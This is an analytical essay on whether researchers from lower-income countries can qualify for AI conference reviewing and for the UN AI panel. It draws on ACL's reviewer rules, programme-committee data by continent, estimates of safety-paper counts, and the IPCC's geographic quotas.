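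Under ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025), reviewers for the ACL's conferences needed two papers at the main ACL venues, plus a third anywhere in the ACL Anthology or at a major AI venue. Papers at national conferences such as TALN or ROCLING could count only as the third, so researchers who had published only at those conferences did not qualify. The previous rule was stricter, requiring three papers at the main venues.

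This year ACL ran short of reviewers. The figures in the table come from a letter ACL Rolling Review published in June. The last row follows from the minimum of three reviews per paper in ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants*.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Qualified area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
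| Reviews needed per reviewer | 3.7 | 4.8 | +32% |

Authors with no available publication record submitted 38% of the May papers, or about 6,500. In response, ACL adopted the *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which takes effect with this month's deadline. Each submission must come with a qualified reviewer or chair, and those without one enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. The reviewer or chair need not be an author, but can support only two submissions and must vouch that the paper is ready for a leading conference.

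Under the new rule, newcomers need publications to qualify as reviewers, but they need a qualified reviewer to guarantee that their papers will be read. A doctoral student in Lagos whose supervisor has no qualifying papers must find one elsewhere or rely on the lottery. ACL refused to exempt one submission per newcomer because most authors in the 38% were submitting only one paper.

To soften the effect, ACL broadened its reviewer criteria in August. It also plans to match newcomers with mentors, consider applications from people with equivalent experience, and certify people who have reviewed under a qualified colleague. NeurIPS has closed that last route by forbidding reviewers to delegate a review to a junior colleague, partly, it says, because it cannot check the colleague's conflicts of interest. ACL has not reported which countries the 38% came from, so the effect on lower-income countries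 is unknown.

### Whether committees reflect the authors

Nobody seems to have published the countries of reviewers at the main conferences, but there is evidence from computer systems, the field that covers networks, operating systems and cloud computing. *How international are international computing conferences?* (Garcia Lopez, López Alet and colleagues, 2026) examines 9,712 papers accepted at 13 systems conferences from 2012 to 2024. It also uses hand-compiled lists of the programme committees, whose members review the submissions. The committees had 14,996 places, which 6,917 people filled.

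They assigned each paper to the continent where most of its authors work, and calculated for each conference and continent

gap = committee share − paper share.

A negative gap means that a continent has fewer committee places than its papers would predict. The table shows the gaps for 2020 to 2024, in percentage points, at seven of the conferences.

| Conference | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
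| ATC | −38.0 | +31.9 |
| ICDCS | −21.2 | +14.8 |
| EuroSys | −15.8 | +8.1 |
| SIGCOMM | −14.0 | +12.4 |
| ASPLOS | −12.9 | +14.6 |
| OSDI | −11.8 | +21.8 |
| Middleware | −2.2 | −5.9 |

ATC is the extreme case. In 2024, 63% of its papers came from Asia and 27% from the United States, but 75% of its committee was American and 17.6% Asian. Relative to their share of papers, American researchers had about ten times as many committee seats as Asian researchers.

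Committees normally lag somewhat behind authorship if organisers recruit past authors. The Asian share of ATC authorship rose steadily from about 5% in 2012. If the rise was even, it passed 17.6%, the Asian share of the 2024 committee, between 2014 and 2015, which is a lag of about nine years. A rule like ICML's would let people qualify much sooner, so delay alone probably does not explain the gap. Joint papers may explain some of it. At NSDI, SIGCOMM and EuroSys, more than 40% of Asian papers had an author at a North American institution, and organisers may have known and invited that author instead of an Asian co-author. Some Asian researchers may also have declined invitations, which Garcia Lopez and colleagues did not study.

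They also measured the diversity of papers and of committee places across North America, Europe and Asia, as the chance that two drawn at random come from different continents. Over the whole period, all 13 committees were less diverse than their conferences' papers, but in 2024 four were more diverse. A more diverse committee can still under-represent Asia if most of the conference's papers are Asian. ICDCS, for example, scored 0.64 for its 2024 committee and 0.57 for its papers, but has the second-largest Asian gap in the table.

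These results come from one field and give only continental totals, so they cannot be used to calculate a Global South figure with or without China, which drove most of the growth at ATC. A gap in percentage points would also be useless for Africa. A continent with 0.5% of the papers and no committee places would have a gap of only −0.5, whereas dividing its committee share by its paper share would give zero, showing that its researchers were completely absent. For lower-income countries, more papers may take many years to bring more committee places, since even Asia's much larger share of papers did not bring them quickly.

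### An estimate for the main conferences

The number of safety papers from lower-income countries is a rough guide to how many specialists live there. In the income table from Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, the latest ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR have 12,076 papers' worth of credit with a known country. Lower-income countries have 130.3, or 1.1%. At the 6.4% safety share from Silva's study, that would be 8.3 safety papers. ETO's estimate for all AI research is lower, about 2%, which gives

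130.3 × 0.02 = 2.6 papers.

The table also applies both shares to the other groups. The figures without China are again based on the assumption that China holds between 95% and 99% of the upper-middle-income credit.

| Group | Credit, in papers | Safety papers at 2% | Safety papers at 6.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 8,457.8 | 169 | 541 |
| Low and middle income, with China | 3,618.2 | 72 | 232 |
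| Low and middle income, without China | 165 to 305 | 3 to 6 | 11 to 20 |
| Lower-income | 130.3 | 2.6 | 8.3 |

We can roughly convert paper credit into a number of people. MacroPolo's sample of NeurIPS 2022 papers averaged 4.7 authors per paper, so 2.6 to 8.3 papers' worth of credit would correspond to 12 to 39 authors. Many of them will be students, and some will be counted twice. If only 22% have two or more papers on safety or ethics, as in Roytburg and Miller's data, a strict specialist rule would leave three to nine people. An assessment body that reserved nine or ten places for lower-income countries would have to appoint nearly all of them.

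The estimate is crude in several other ways. Including two more years of each conference raises the lower-income credit from 130 to 255 papers, and would raise the 2.6 to about 5. The count could also miss papers whose affiliations were unresolved. If lower-income institutions are five times as common among unresolved affiliations as among resolved ones, the 2.6 becomes 4.6. The 2% figure is an average for all AI research up to 2023, under ETO's broad definition of safety. ETO also found that safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, so the share may since have risen. But researchers in lower-income countries may work on safety more or less often than others, and no published count shows which.

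The largest omission is research published outside the three main conferences. ETO counts an average of nearly 390 safety articles a year from India alone, while a count limited to those conferences includes fewer than ten papers a year from all lower-income countries combined.

| Criterion | People or papers that meet it |
|---|---|
| Two or more safety or ethics papers, with at least one safety paper at a main conference in the latest year | Perhaps 3 to 9 people in lower-income countries |
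| Any safety paper at a main conference in the latest year | Perhaps 12 to 39 people in lower-income countries |
| A safety article in any venue, 2019–2024 | The authors of 2,327 articles in India alone |
| A doctorate and a record as an AI author or inventor | About 9,300 people in India alone |
| An application to the UN Panel | An unknown part of more than 2,600 people |

The fourth row combines the two Zeki figures for India that Stanford HAI published. No row covers doctors, lawyers, security engineers or officials who have worked with AI systems but published nothing about them.

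If a tenth of the UN's applicants came from lower-income countries, that would be 260 people, or 7 to 20 times the number in the second row. Some may not be qualified, so 260 is an upper limit on the number of qualified people in that group. The UN was also looking for a wider range of people than a machine learning conference would. For example, Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the Panel, presumably would not meet ICML's two-paper rule for reviewers.

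### The climate panel's experience

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, faced the same problem much earlier. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's scientific leaders choose authors from those lists and from other people known through their publications and work. They must also consider gender, geography, previous experience and the range of scientific views. Each chapter should have at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more.

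The IPCC therefore uses publications to find candidates and a geographical rule to choose among them. It reports that 37% of authors on its fifth assessment and 44% on its sixth came from developing countries and economies in transition. The share for the seventh, now in preparation, is about half. These totals include China and Russia without listing them separately, so they overstate the share from poorer countries.

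IPCC authors assess existing research rather than carry out new studies, so a team with more developing-country authors may end up citing much the same papers as before. Membership figures don't show whether this happens. A test would count the references in successive reports by author country, then separate the effect of new authors from the growth of climate research in China and India. The same test would work for the UN Panel, with its first reference list as the baseline.

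### Whether publication should decide who is eligible

Supporters of a publication rule can draw on arguments from peer review. ICML reasons that research experience lets a reviewer judge a paper's methods and findings, and that having published teaches people how peer review works. ACL Rolling Review adds that too varied a pool would judge papers by the standards of other fields and frustrate authors. Both arguments also apply to risk assessment. Someone who has never tested a model may not notice that its developers trained it on the test questions. Publications are also public, which makes it harder for a government to pass off a political ally as an expert.

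Conference rules on who may review are meant to protect the quality of machine learning papers, but a risk assessment also covers jobs, fraud and health, and writing two ICML papers does not prepare someone to judge a labour survey. Conferences also adjust these rules when they need more reviewers. ICML's programme chairs may broaden the criteria, and ACL lowered its threshold in May because it had too few reviewers. Since the threshold is a compromise between quality and supply, an assessment body with different needs could reasonably set a different one.

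A publication record also depends partly on money. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues argue that the cost of computing keeps people in low- and middle-income countries out of AI development, and note that Africa is largely missing from the list of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers. If they are right, a strict publication rule partly selects for access to hardware. China, a middle-income country, shows that this barrier does not apply to the whole group.

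Wider criteria could bring in relevant knowledge that is never presented at a conference. A hospital manager in India who has run an AI screening programme knows how often staff override the system, and a Kenyan engineer who investigates mobile-money scams knows which safeguards criminals get around. Such experience is harder to verify than a list of papers, and a member without technical training may have to defer to colleagues on most chapters, which would give their country a seat but little influence. Both problems seem manageable. ACL plans to judge equivalent experience case by case, and the UN assessed 2,600 applications without requiring papers. A body can also assign each chapter to people who know its subject.

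Wider criteria enlarge the pool in Canada as well as in Uganda, so they may not do much to raise the share of experts from lower-income countries. This matters for a body that picks the most prominent people, but much less for the UN Panel, which can take no more than two members of any nationality. The Panel needs enough good candidates in each country, and 50 Ugandans are enough for that even if Canada has 5,000.

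Some people doubt that Panel membership matters much. The United Nations describes the Panel's task as "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so a Ugandan member can point out that no study covers Uganda but cannot supply one. Envoy's *Global AI Governance Must Start With Global AI Knowledge Creation*, an opinion piece by Steinert, Reyes-González and Tavares, similarly argues that inclusion "requires more than a seat at the table" and that governments should change how researchers produce and share knowledge.

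Although this limits what a balanced panel can be expected to achieve, it is a poor reason to accept an unbalanced one. Members can find overlooked studies, as Alhanai's work on African languages may illustrate, and can stop colleagues from applying American results to countries where most people work informally. The Panel may also set up working groups, consult outside experts and write thematic briefs. It could use these to bring in evidence that its first report lacked, though it is not obliged to.

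### Publishing the numbers

Steinert, Reyes-González and Tavares want the UN Panel to publish a yearly Collaboration Equity Index that would track research partnerships between richer and poorer regions, partnerships among poorer regions, data sharing, and access to computing. They also suggest that regional research centres report to the Panel each year, and that a fund support projects led jointly by institutions at different levels of development.

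A single index would have some of the same problems as the diversity scores that Freire and colleagues gave to AI conferences. It could rise because access to computing improved, even if research partnerships declined, and readers would not know which had changed. China could also distort it. The opinion piece describes the link between the United States and China as the most dynamic in AI research. Under UNCTAD's list, every paper with authors from both countries would count as a North-South partnership, so the index could be high even if Africa had hardly any partners. Separate figures for China would solve this.

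Counting joint papers also rewards token participation, because an American team can raise the total by adding one junior author from Kenya. The opinion piece's industrial policy proposals include a better measure. They would judge foreign companies' local partnerships partly by the share of local researchers in leading roles. The equivalent for papers would be to report first authors as well as all authors.

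Plain counts would take less work to produce than an index and would be easier to check. Garcia Lopez and colleagues have put their data on a public website, but they had to collect committee lists by hand because conferences publish them in different formats and sometimes not at all. Organisers already hold most of this information. ACL now requires every author to have a complete OpenReview profile, whereas it previously let some co-authors register with only an email address. If those profiles give current affiliations, ACL could use them to report submissions, acceptances and reviewers by country without naming anyone.

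The United Nations could do the same for its 2,600 applicants by publishing how many came from each country and how many of those its reviewers considered qualified. Those numbers would help explain why some countries have no member.
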